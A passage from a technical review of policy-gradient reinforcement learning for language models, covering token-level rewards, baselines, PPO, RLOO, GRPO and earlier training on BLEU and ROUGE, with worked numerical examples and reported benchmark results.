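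A learner that sees the token rewards can rule out many replies at once. Adding a token never raises a reply's probability, so if an opening is less probable than the best reply, every reply that begins with it is too. If the best reply has a probability of at least *A*^(−ξ), the learner needs to try at most *A*^(ξ+1) replies, or *A*ᴴ if that is smaller. In their example, there are two tokens (*A* = 2), replies are three tokens long (*H* = 3) and the best reply has a probability of one half (ξ = 1), so the learner needs to try 4 replies instead of 8.

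The proof is sound, but it relies on rewards that are never positive. If later tokens could earn a positive reward, a poor opening might still lead to the best reply, so the learner couldn't abandon it. The proof also requires exact token rewards, and obtaining them is the main difficulty. Even the shorter search is impractical at realistic sizes, since with 32,000 tokens and ξ = 1 it could take a billion replies. RLHF works with far fewer because it starts from a model that already writes sensible text and because an update on one reply changes the probabilities of similar ones.

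The experiments are better evidence. In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), Zhong and colleagues first train a copy of the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then reward each token according to how much more probable it is under this copy than under the starting model, and use PPO to optimise these token rewards together with an ordinary score at the end of the reply. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy, RTO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the replies, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, the style-corrected win rates were 20.3% for RTO and 16.2% for PPO. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

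In two further experiments, Zhong and colleagues varied the timing of the reward and its amount separately. Moving the token rewards to the end of each sentence lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.0% to 23.8%, and moving them all to the end of the reply lowered it to 21.1%. In the second experiment, they kept the token rewards but subtracted their sum at the last token, so that each reply's total equalled its ordinary score. The win rate was then 27.5%, so earlier feedback seems to explain most of the gain. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters while the RTO versions used one with 1 billion. All these scores come from automatic judges and a single base model.

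### Spreading the final reward over the tokens

RTO needs an extra round of training to obtain its token rewards. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take them from the reward model that RLHF already has. They let it score the unfinished reply after every token and define the token's reward as the change in score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - R(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

These add up to the score of the finished reply minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score is the same for every reply to it, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking of replies nor the best policy. This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy.

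The formula closely resembles the one for the advantage. If the reward model gave the bare prompt 0.42 and "It's" 1.05, the token rewards for "It's Canberra" would be +0.63 and −0.05, exactly the advantages. But a reward model trained on finished replies need not score beginnings this way. Suppose it scores fragments low and gives "It's" −1. The token rewards are then −1.42 and +2, which still add up to 0.58, but the first is strongly negative even though "It's" is a good opening. An algorithm with exact values would still compute the same advantages, because it would also count the +2 to come. Redistribution can therefore help only when the values are inexact, and a poor reward model can make the estimates worse.

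Li and colleagues tested their method on question answering (the Nectar dataset) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). Its average reward model score was higher than PPO's in all six comparisons. GPT-4's judgements were less uniform. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of replies that GPT-4 judged better than those of the fine-tuned starting model, minus the share it judged worse.

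| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

Redistribution clearly helped in three of the six cases and made little difference in the others. Another experiment used RLOO, an algorithm without a value network, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With redistribution, the helpfulness score rose but the share of safe replies fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

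How the reward is divided among tokens also matters. An earlier method divides it according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each token. On the question-answering task with LLaMA, this method earned an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't capture a token's actual contribution. When they added random noise to their own token rewards and cancelled it at the last token, training still worked better than with a single final reward. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the better results don't prove the token rewards were accurate.

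### Reward models for tokens and sentences

Another approach trains a model to judge tokens directly. People find it very hard to label single tokens, so *TLCR* (2024) gets the labels from GPT-4. Given a prompt, a rejected reply and the reply the rater preferred, GPT-4 improves the rejected reply with as few edits as possible. The words it removes count as negative, the words it adds count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A network then learns to predict the label of each token in context, and its confidence becomes a reward between −1 and 1.

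If GPT-4 followed the raters' preference in the Australian example, it would replace "Canberra" with "Sydney", and the false word would get the positive label. Finer rewards identify more precisely which parts of a text raters liked, but they don't correct the raters' mistakes.

With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, while PPO with whole-reply rewards scored 4.68. GPT-4 both judged the benchmark and supplied the labels, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. A small human evaluation also favored the method. Five people chose among four models' replies to 100 prompts, and 45% of their votes went to the model with token rewards.

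These token rewards don't have to add up to any score for the whole reply, so unlike redistribution they can change which reply is best. When the researchers removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer replies, which earned more positive rewards. When they removed the positive rewards, it wrote shorter replies, which incurred fewer penalties. Using both kinds kept the length stable in their experiments, but the total reward still depends on the number of tokens. The network's predictions matched 81.4% of the held-out labels, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

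Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, object that a single token often means too little to score, so they reward sentences instead. A separate program splits the reply into sentences, and each sentence's reward is the difference between the reward model's output after it and before it. The reply's score is a weighted sum of these differences, with weights the network learns, so they can train the model on ordinary comparisons of whole replies. The weights are needed because, if they were all equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel, as they do in redistribution, leaving an ordinary reward model.

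The sentence-level model was 2.7 points more accurate than a whole-reply model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each reward model and had another language model compare the policies' replies to 805 prompts. The policy trained with sentence rewards won 58.5% of the comparisons against the one trained with whole-reply rewards, but only 51.4% after correction for length. With 805 prompts, a result that close to 50% could easily be chance. It had a clearer lead over the policy trained with token-level rewards, winning 62.8% after the same correction.

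Qiu and colleagues also computed sentence rewards from a reward model trained only on whole replies, much as Li and colleagues did in their redistribution method. The resulting policy lost 59.5% of comparisons with Qiu and colleagues' own method, after correction for length. They conclude that such reward models make errors on unfinished replies. Li and colleagues' gains from redistribution seem to conflict with this result, but the difference in training algorithms may explain why. Their large gains came with PPO, whose value network can learn to offset a misleading score for a fragment. Their gains were small with RLOO, which, like Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, has no value network. No experiment has yet varied the algorithm and the reward model separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

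### Conversations and tools

The description so far assumes one prompt and one reply, an assumption Chaudhari and colleagues state explicitly. In a conversation, the user's messages also become part of the state, as do the results when a model calls a search engine or runs a program. The next state then depends on the user or the tool, so the transition is neither deterministic nor known in advance.

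A common shortcut is to treat the earlier turns of a conversation as a fixed prompt and train only on the latest reply, as *TLCR* does. A clarifying question then gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible later. Rewarding the whole conversation would solve this, and the policy gradient would still work. The probability of a conversation includes the user's choices as well as the model's, but the user's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient.

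Dividing the credit becomes harder. Suppose half of the users who read "Unsure" ask the model to look the answer up, and it then finds the right page and earns a reward of 1. The other half leave, and the reward is 0. The value after "Unsure" rises from 0 to 0.50, and the value at the start rises from 0.42 to 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.42 = 0.72. The advantage of "Unsure" is now 0.50 − 0.72 = −0.22. If the user stays, the final reward of 1 is 0.28 above the starting value. That difference is the sum of −0.22 for the model's choice to say "Unsure" and 0.50 for the user's choice to stay.

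The derivation of RTO's token rewards includes a term for this kind of luck, the difference between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that actually follows. Zhong and colleagues can set this term to zero because appending a token has only one possible result. In this conversation the term is plus or minus 0.5, and a method that omitted it would credit "Unsure" with +0.28 when the user stays and −0.72 when the user leaves.

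## How a policy gradient learns from a score

Nobody can observe the true value of an unfinished reply. A developer has only the replies sampled from the policy and one score for each. A policy gradient uses these to estimate how to change the policy's parameters.

### The score-function identity

The aim is the gradient of the expected reward *J*, the average score over all possible replies:

$$\begin{aligned}
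\nabla J(\theta) &= \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \\
&= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

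The first line is the definition. In the second, the gradient moves inside the sum and applies only to the probability, because each score is a fixed number. The calculation therefore doesn't use the reward's derivative.

The second line is exact but useless in practice, because it sums over every possible reply and its terms are not weighted by probabilities that a developer could sample from. The third line multiplies and divides each term by the reply's probability. The fourth uses the rule that the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity. The sum is now weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so it is an average that a developer can estimate from sampled replies.

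The result is the score-function identity. (Statisticians call ∇ log π the score function, a name unrelated to the score a rater gives.) Moving the parameters along the gradient of a reply's log-probability makes that reply more probable, so applying the identity means raising the probability of whatever the policy wrote in proportion to its score. A reply with a reward of 2 counts twice as much as one with a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes a reply less probable.

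The rule is also easy to program. Lambert points out that the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The program therefore adds these up, multiplies the sum by the reward and runs ordinary backpropagation on the result.

### The gradient in the Australian example

A logit is the number that the logistic function turns into a probability. In the example, one logit sets the probability of "It's" rather than "Unsure" (0.40), and a second sets the probability of "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" after "It's" (0.05). The derivative of the log-probability of "It's" or "Sydney" with respect to its logit is 1 minus that token's probability. For the alternative token, "Unsure" or "Canberra", the derivative with respect to the same logit is minus the probability of "It's" or "Sydney", respectively.

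| Reply | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability, first logit | Gradient of log-probability, second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.38 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.02 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the rows gives the exact policy gradient, which is 0.38 × 1 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 2 × 0.60 = 0.252 for the first logit and 0.38 × 1 × (−0.05) + 0.02 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.019 for the second.

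The policy hardly ever writes the reply with the highest score, so that reply has little influence at first. One step along the exact gradient, with a step size of 1, raises the probability of "It's" from 0.40 to 0.46, but that of "Sydney" only from 0.050 to 0.051. After ten steps, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.07, and the probability of the correct reply, "It's Canberra", has risen from 0.38 to about 0.80. If training stopped there, it would seem to have made the model more truthful. But the second gradient keeps growing, and after 31 steps "Sydney" is more probable than "Canberra".

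Supervised training uses the same log-probability gradients. If the policy writes "It's Canberra" and earns a reward of 1, the update is identical to a supervised step on a demonstration with those words. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes the text and the reward sets the size of the step. This difference matters most for rare text. A demonstration that reads "It's Sydney" would move the second logit by 0.95, fifty times the average policy gradient of 0.019, because supervised training supplies the rare reply, whereas reinforcement learning can use it only when the model writes it.

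### Noise and baselines

A real training run estimates the gradient from samples. With a single reply, the estimate for the first logit is 0 for "Unsure", 0.60 for "It's Canberra" and 1.20 for "It's Sydney". Weighted by the probability of each reply, these estimates average to the correct 0.252, but their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.102. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.32, larger than the gradient.

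The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline from the reward. With the starting value of 0.42 as the baseline, the three estimates become 0.168, 0.348 and 0.948. Their mean is still 0.252, but the variance drops to 0.017. Without the baseline, a developer would need six times as many samples for the same precision.

The mean doesn't change because the log-probability gradient itself averages to zero:

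$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise them all at once. In the example, "It's" contributes 0.40 × 0.60 and "Unsure" contributes 0.60 × (−0.40), which cancel. The baseline may depend on the prompt, and even on other replies to it, but it must not depend on the reply it is subtracted from. (The same result covers the penalty for drift, which does change with the parameters, because the extra term this adds to the gradient also averages to zero.)

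A baseline also lets training learn from poor replies. "Unsure" makes up 60% of the samples, but its reward is 0, so it causes no update without a baseline. Adding one gives it a weight of −0.42, so each sampled "Unsure" makes "It's" more probable.

The average reward is the most common baseline, but it doesn't minimize variance. Han and Hu derive the baseline that does, which weights each reply's reward by the squared size of its log-probability gradient. For the first logit of the example, this baseline is 0.63 instead of 0.42 and cuts the variance further, to 0.007. Long replies have larger gradients because more tokens contribute to them, and they tend to earn higher rewards, so Han and Hu expect the best baseline to be above the average in practice. The best baseline differs between prompts, and estimating it takes several replies to each prompt.

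Baselines help much less with the rare reply. For the second logit, a baseline of 0.42 leaves a variance of 0.045, so a developer must average about 125 replies to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the gradient. Of the sampled replies, 60% leave this logit unchanged, 38% lower it slightly and 2% raise it by 1.50. In a small batch without "Sydney", the update makes "Sydney" less probable, even though the exact gradient would make it more probable.

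### Why the starting model matters

A model with random parameters would give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens roughly the same probability. If "It's" and "Canberra" are one token each, it would write "It's Canberra" about once in 2.5 billion attempts. Almost every batch would be gibberish with the same low reward. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline would make every sample's weight zero, and without a baseline the updates would be noise.

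Several early studies of text generation found that REINFORCE fails when every word in the vocabulary is a possible action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) objects that these studies started from random or weak models. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its samples are sensible text with different scores, and comparing them is informative. The paper argues that this also makes the gradient estimates much less noisy than in the games and robot simulations for which researchers designed the more elaborate algorithms.

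The starting model also limits what training can find. A reply with a probability of one in a billion has no effect, however high its reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, notes that reinforcement learning can still reach good replies that are not in the fine-tuning data. It does so gradually, as each update changes what the policy samples next.

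### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992. It applies the identity directly:

1. Take a prompt and let the policy write a reply.
2. Score the reply and subtract a baseline.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the reply's log-probability.
4. Change the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where α is the step size. The process then repeats with a new reply from the updated policy. In practice a program averages step 4 over a batch of prompts. Ahmadian and colleagues use the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline, which costs almost nothing to compute but takes no account of how hard a particular prompt is.

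### PPO

Writing replies is slow, and REINFORCE uses each one only once. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) reuses them for several updates, and it replaces the single baseline with a prediction for every token:

1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the replies. A value network, usually another copy of the language model with one number as its output, predicts the value at each token.
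3. The program computes an advantage *Aₜ* for each token from the score and the predictions.
4. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch, typically between one and four, to raise the average over all tokens of

$$\min\left( \rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

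5. It trains the value network to reduce the squared error of its predictions, then starts again with new replies.

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and ε is often 0.2. At the first gradient step on the batch, the current policy is the same as π_old, so every ratio ρ is 1. The update is then an ordinary policy gradient weighted by the advantages, and clipping has no effect until the second step.

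The minimum makes the limit one-sided. Suppose an update has raised the probability of "It's" from 0.40 to 0.50, a ratio of 1.25. The token's advantage is +0.63, so its objective stays at 1.2 × 0.63 = 0.756 however much further the probability rises, and its gradient is zero. If the advantage were negative, the gradient would not be zero, and the next step could undo the mistaken increase.

The limit restricts rare tokens most. "Sydney", with a probability of 0.05, reaches it when that probability rises to 0.06, but "Canberra", at 0.95, can never reach it because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lambert warns that clipping can therefore prevent a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a chain of reasoning. CISPO, a more recent algorithm, also limits the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight, so every token keeps some gradient.

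Step 3 involves a choice about how far to trust the value network. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the changes in predicted value from the current token to the end, and shrinks the change *l* tokens later by a factor λˡ:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \left( r_{t+l} + V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l} \right),$$

where *V* is a prediction and *r* the reward at a token. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the prediction at the current token. This is unbiased but noisy. With λ = 0, only the next change in prediction counts, so there is less noise but any error in the value network goes straight into the advantage.

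### RLOO and GRPO

PPO can require four large models in memory at once, namely the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value network. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without the value network. The policy writes *k* replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The update averages *Aᵢ* ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) over the *k* replies. A reply's own reward isn't part of its baseline, so the estimate remains unbiased. The baseline also adapts to the prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes RLOO as combining the low memory use of REINFORCE with lower variance, though the additional replies take time to generate.

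GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used it to train its reasoning model R1. It also compares replies to the same prompt, but subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where *G* is the number of replies. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, and GRPO uses it in PPO's clipped objective. The following group of four replies shows the weights that each method would give.

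| Reply | Reward | RLOO | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| "Unsure" | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| "It's Canberra" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "It's Sydney" | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

The RLOO weights are 4/3 times the differences from the group mean. Han and Hu prove that the factor is *G*/(*G* − 1) in general, so Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, is the same algorithm as RLOO with a different step size.

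Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it removes the scale of the rewards. A group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 gets the same weights as one with 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. If the rewards come from a reward model, a difference of 0.01 may be only error, yet GRPO gives it as much weight as a real difference in quality. Removing the division also has a drawback. When only one attempt in many solves a hard mathematics problem, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives that rare success more weight, which Lambert considers a potentially valuable signal.

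The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each reply before averaging over replies, so each token of a four-token reply counts 1.75 times as much as each token of a seven-token reply with the same advantage. Training therefore corrects each token of a long wrong reply less than each token of a short one.

### Which parts matter in short replies

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these choices on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), using models with about 7 billion parameters and texts of up to 512 tokens. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with reference texts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

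| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value network, without clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two replies | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four replies | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The results suggest that most of PPO's components were unnecessary in this setting. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of the terms in an average batch, and switching it off slightly improved the reward. The reward was also highest at λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value network's intermediate predictions.

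However, the comparison may understate what PPO can do. In the Llama conversations, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four replies, which suggests something went wrong in the PPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues also used no human judges and did not examine whether the policies had over-optimised the reward model.

RLOO also did better than RAFT, which fine-tunes on only the best of the same samples. With four replies per prompt, the average win rate was 61.9% for RLOO and 59.5% for RAFT. RAFT discards all but the top reply, whereas RLOO also learns from the poor ones. RLOO was also more robust to random noise in the rewards, since noise can easily change which reply RAFT keeps.

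### Long reasoning and the value network

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) later explained how a value network can cause short replies. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning. A rule scored each answer 1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't. With ordinary PPO, the replies soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

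They traced this to two faults. The first was the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. The copy tends to give unfinished replies low scores, so its predictions rose toward the end of a reply, and each rise was counted as an advantage. These errors accumulated and inflated the advantages of early tokens most, so the policy learned to favour those tokens and end its replies sooner.

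The second fault was training the value network with the usual λ of 0.95. The signal from a final reward is multiplied by λ for each token back from the end, so only 0.6% of it remains 100 tokens back, and practically none remains 1,000 tokens back.

The remedy was to train the value network on replies from the fixed starting model before reinforcement learning began, then use λ = 1 for the value network and a lower λ for the policy. On recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% at the first attempt and GRPO solved 35.8%. Pretraining the value network raised PPO's score to 29.4%, and making both changes raised it to 41.9%. At least on this task, a good value network can therefore work better than a group average, but using a bad one is much worse than using none.

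Their results also qualify Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about λ. With the value network's λ fixed at 1, the policy scored highest (41.9%) with its own λ at 0.99 and lowest (29.4%) at 1. Replies of thousands of tokens give a noisier gradient than summaries do, so accepting a little bias to reduce the noise seems to help. But each setting appears to rest on a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

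### Comparisons from 2026

In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight replies per problem, and measured average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
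|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| GRPO without ratios and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| The same, also without the group baseline | 22.6 | 30.9 |
| GRPO with only above-average replies | 17.0 | 35.7 |

Removing the ratios and clipping improved results by about one point, which is too little to show a benefit, and a Llama model did worse without them on two Chinese benchmarks. Removing the baseline mattered much more and left the larger Qwen model less accurate than it was before training. A baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it reduces noise, and with only eight replies per problem the noise was evidently large enough to matter.

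In the last row, ignoring below-average replies does change the average gradient, because the positive and negative weights no longer balance. The smaller model ended up worse than before training. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, though the larger model still gained 2.9 points without it.

GRPO is not always the most stable choice. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared GRPO, REINFORCE and PPO for training models that answer questions by running searches. GRPO training often collapsed, while the other two converged steadily. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that need one fact, but GRPO did better on questions that combine several.

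Of the components in these studies, a baseline suited to the prompt has the most consistent support. Clipping contributes little when updates are small and use fresh samples. A value network is worth training only if its predictions are accurate, which is harder to achieve for longer replies.

### Replies from a slightly different policy

A baseline does not bias the policy gradient because the log-probability gradient averages to zero over replies sampled from the policy being trained. This no longer holds if the program that generates the replies computes slightly different probabilities from the program that trains the model. The small experiments avoid this problem, but it has become important in large training runs.

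Suppose the first program draws "It's" with probability 0.35, while the second computes 0.40. The average gradient for the first logit is then 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × (−0.40) = −0.05. If every reply earned a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, but the updates would still lower the probability of "It's" towards the first program's 0.35. The usual ratio weights would bring the average back to zero, but developers often cap large ratios to limit noise, which moves the average away from zero again.

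Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this leftover push "drift". They remove it by subtracting the average log-probability gradient at each token. In the example, the gradients of 0.60 and −0.40 become 0.65 and −0.35, which average to zero under the probabilities that produced the replies. "Score" in the paper's title means the log-probability gradient, not the reward.

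Han and Hu work out when score centering is necessary. If the ratio applies to the whole reply, subtracting the group's average reward already removes the drift, so score centering changes nothing. If each token has its own capped ratio, subtracting the average isn't enough, because the leftover gradient depends on which tokens a reply contains and can be correlated with the reply's reward. They recommend score centering in this case. They give a mathematical argument without experiments, and don't measure how large the bias is in a real training run.

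Exact centering requires the first program's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every token, which would take too much storage. Lambert describes an approximation that records only the most probable tokens. He also reports that many leading laboratories quietly use score centering, but doesn't name them.

### What the proofs guarantee

According to the general theory of stochastic gradient methods, training approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the objective is smooth, the gradient estimates are correct on average with limited variance, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. That point may not be the best policy. Training can also spend a very long time near a poor policy where the gradient is small. In the example, if the probability of "It's" were 0.001, the gradient for its logit would be only about 0.001, even though the expected reward would be about 0.001 out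 of a possible 2.

If each choice has its own logit, exact gradient ascent will eventually leave this region and approach the highest possible reward. In a large network, the same parameters are used for millions of prompts, so an update that raises the reward on one prompt can lower it on another, and training is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

PPO is based on a second guarantee, which applies to single updates. If a new policy improves the token-level substitute objective and stays close enough to the policy that generated the replies, its true expected reward is higher too. PPO doesn't enforce this closeness, and Han and Hu call its clipping a heuristic. Clipping removes the incentive to move a sampled token's probability beyond the limit, but updates on other tokens can still move the policy further from the old one.

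They also point out that the guarantee compares the new policy with the one that wrote the replies, not with the previous version of the model in training. In the example with two programs, the policy that writes the replies has an expected reward of 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37, and the model in training has 0.42. An update to 0.40 satisfies the guarantee but leaves the model worse than before. Keeping the two programs closely matched reduces this risk. Lambert says exact agreement is impossible in practice, so all recent results with language models fall slightly outside what the proofs cover, and developers choose algorithms mainly by what works.

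## What training on automatic text metrics showed

Before human feedback became common, roughly from 2015 to 2021, researchers used policy gradients to train translation and summarisation systems on BLEU and ROUGE. Their experiments test whether a policy gradient can raise a text score that has no derivative, and whether raising the score improves the text. The systems were tiny by current standards, so their scores are outdated. Today's reward models are harder to study than BLEU, which anyone can compute by hand, because nobody can see directly what they measure.

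### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE did not converge in a reasonable time when it started from random parameters. Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore begins with 20 to 25 passes of cross-entropy training on human-written text.

REINFORCE then gradually replaces cross-entropy, starting at the end of the sentence. For a 15-word headline, the model first trains with cross-entropy on the opening 13 words of the reference and writes the last two itself. The program scores the result, and REINFORCE adjusts how the model chooses those two words. After five more passes, the model writes the last four words, then the last six, and so on until it writes the whole headline.

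Ranzato and colleagues compared MIXER with Data as Demonstrator and End-to-End Backprop (E2E), two other methods that show the model its own predictions during training. E2E is a continuous relaxation that feeds the model a weighted mixture of the most probable words. The tasks were writing headlines for news articles, translating German talks into English and captioning photographs. Scores are out of 100.

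| Training | Headlines, ROUGE-2 | Translation, BLEU | Captions, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| E2E | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the highest score on every task, which supports the first claim. But the comparison with E2E is weak evidence about whether a differentiable method could have matched it, because E2E smooths the model's inputs but still uses cross-entropy as its loss and doesn't directly optimize BLEU or ROUGE. In translation, most of MIXER's advantage may not come from training on the metric. MIXER gained 2.99 points, and Data as Demonstrator gained 2.38 without using BLEU in training. The headline results are better evidence that training on the metric helps, because there Data as Demonstrator lowered the score and MIXER raised it by 3.21 points.

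A second test on the headlines used one metric for training and the other for evaluation. Training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1, less than training on ROUGE-2 did but well above the score from cross-entropy training. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from 8.16 to 9.32, while training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80. ROUGE-2 measures recall, so extra words don't lower the score, which may be why the ROUGE-trained model did so badly on BLEU, a metric based on precision.

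No human judged any of these texts. One article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, but MIXER's headline stated that Greece "does not take radical measures".

### Higher scores and human judgement

Google tested the second claim while building the new translation system described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. It counts matching runs of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. "The capital is Sydney" shares six of its ten runs with "The capital is Canberra", so its GLEU is 0.6. For each source sentence, the model sampled 15 translations and used their average reward as the baseline.

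Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English-to-French translation, but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Google then combined eight French models into one system and asked bilingual raters to score 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| System, English to French | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
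| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The Google team offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters value. In the table, the first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 human-score points higher than the older system. At that rate, a BLEU gain of 0.81 would raise the human score by roughly 0.14, which might not show up in a sample of 500 sentences. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the extra BLEU was worthless, but Google had enough doubt to leave reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data.

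*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports a much larger gap. Its models summarised news articles, and the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the reference summary. The baseline was the score of the summary the model wrote when it always picked the most probable word. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

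| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

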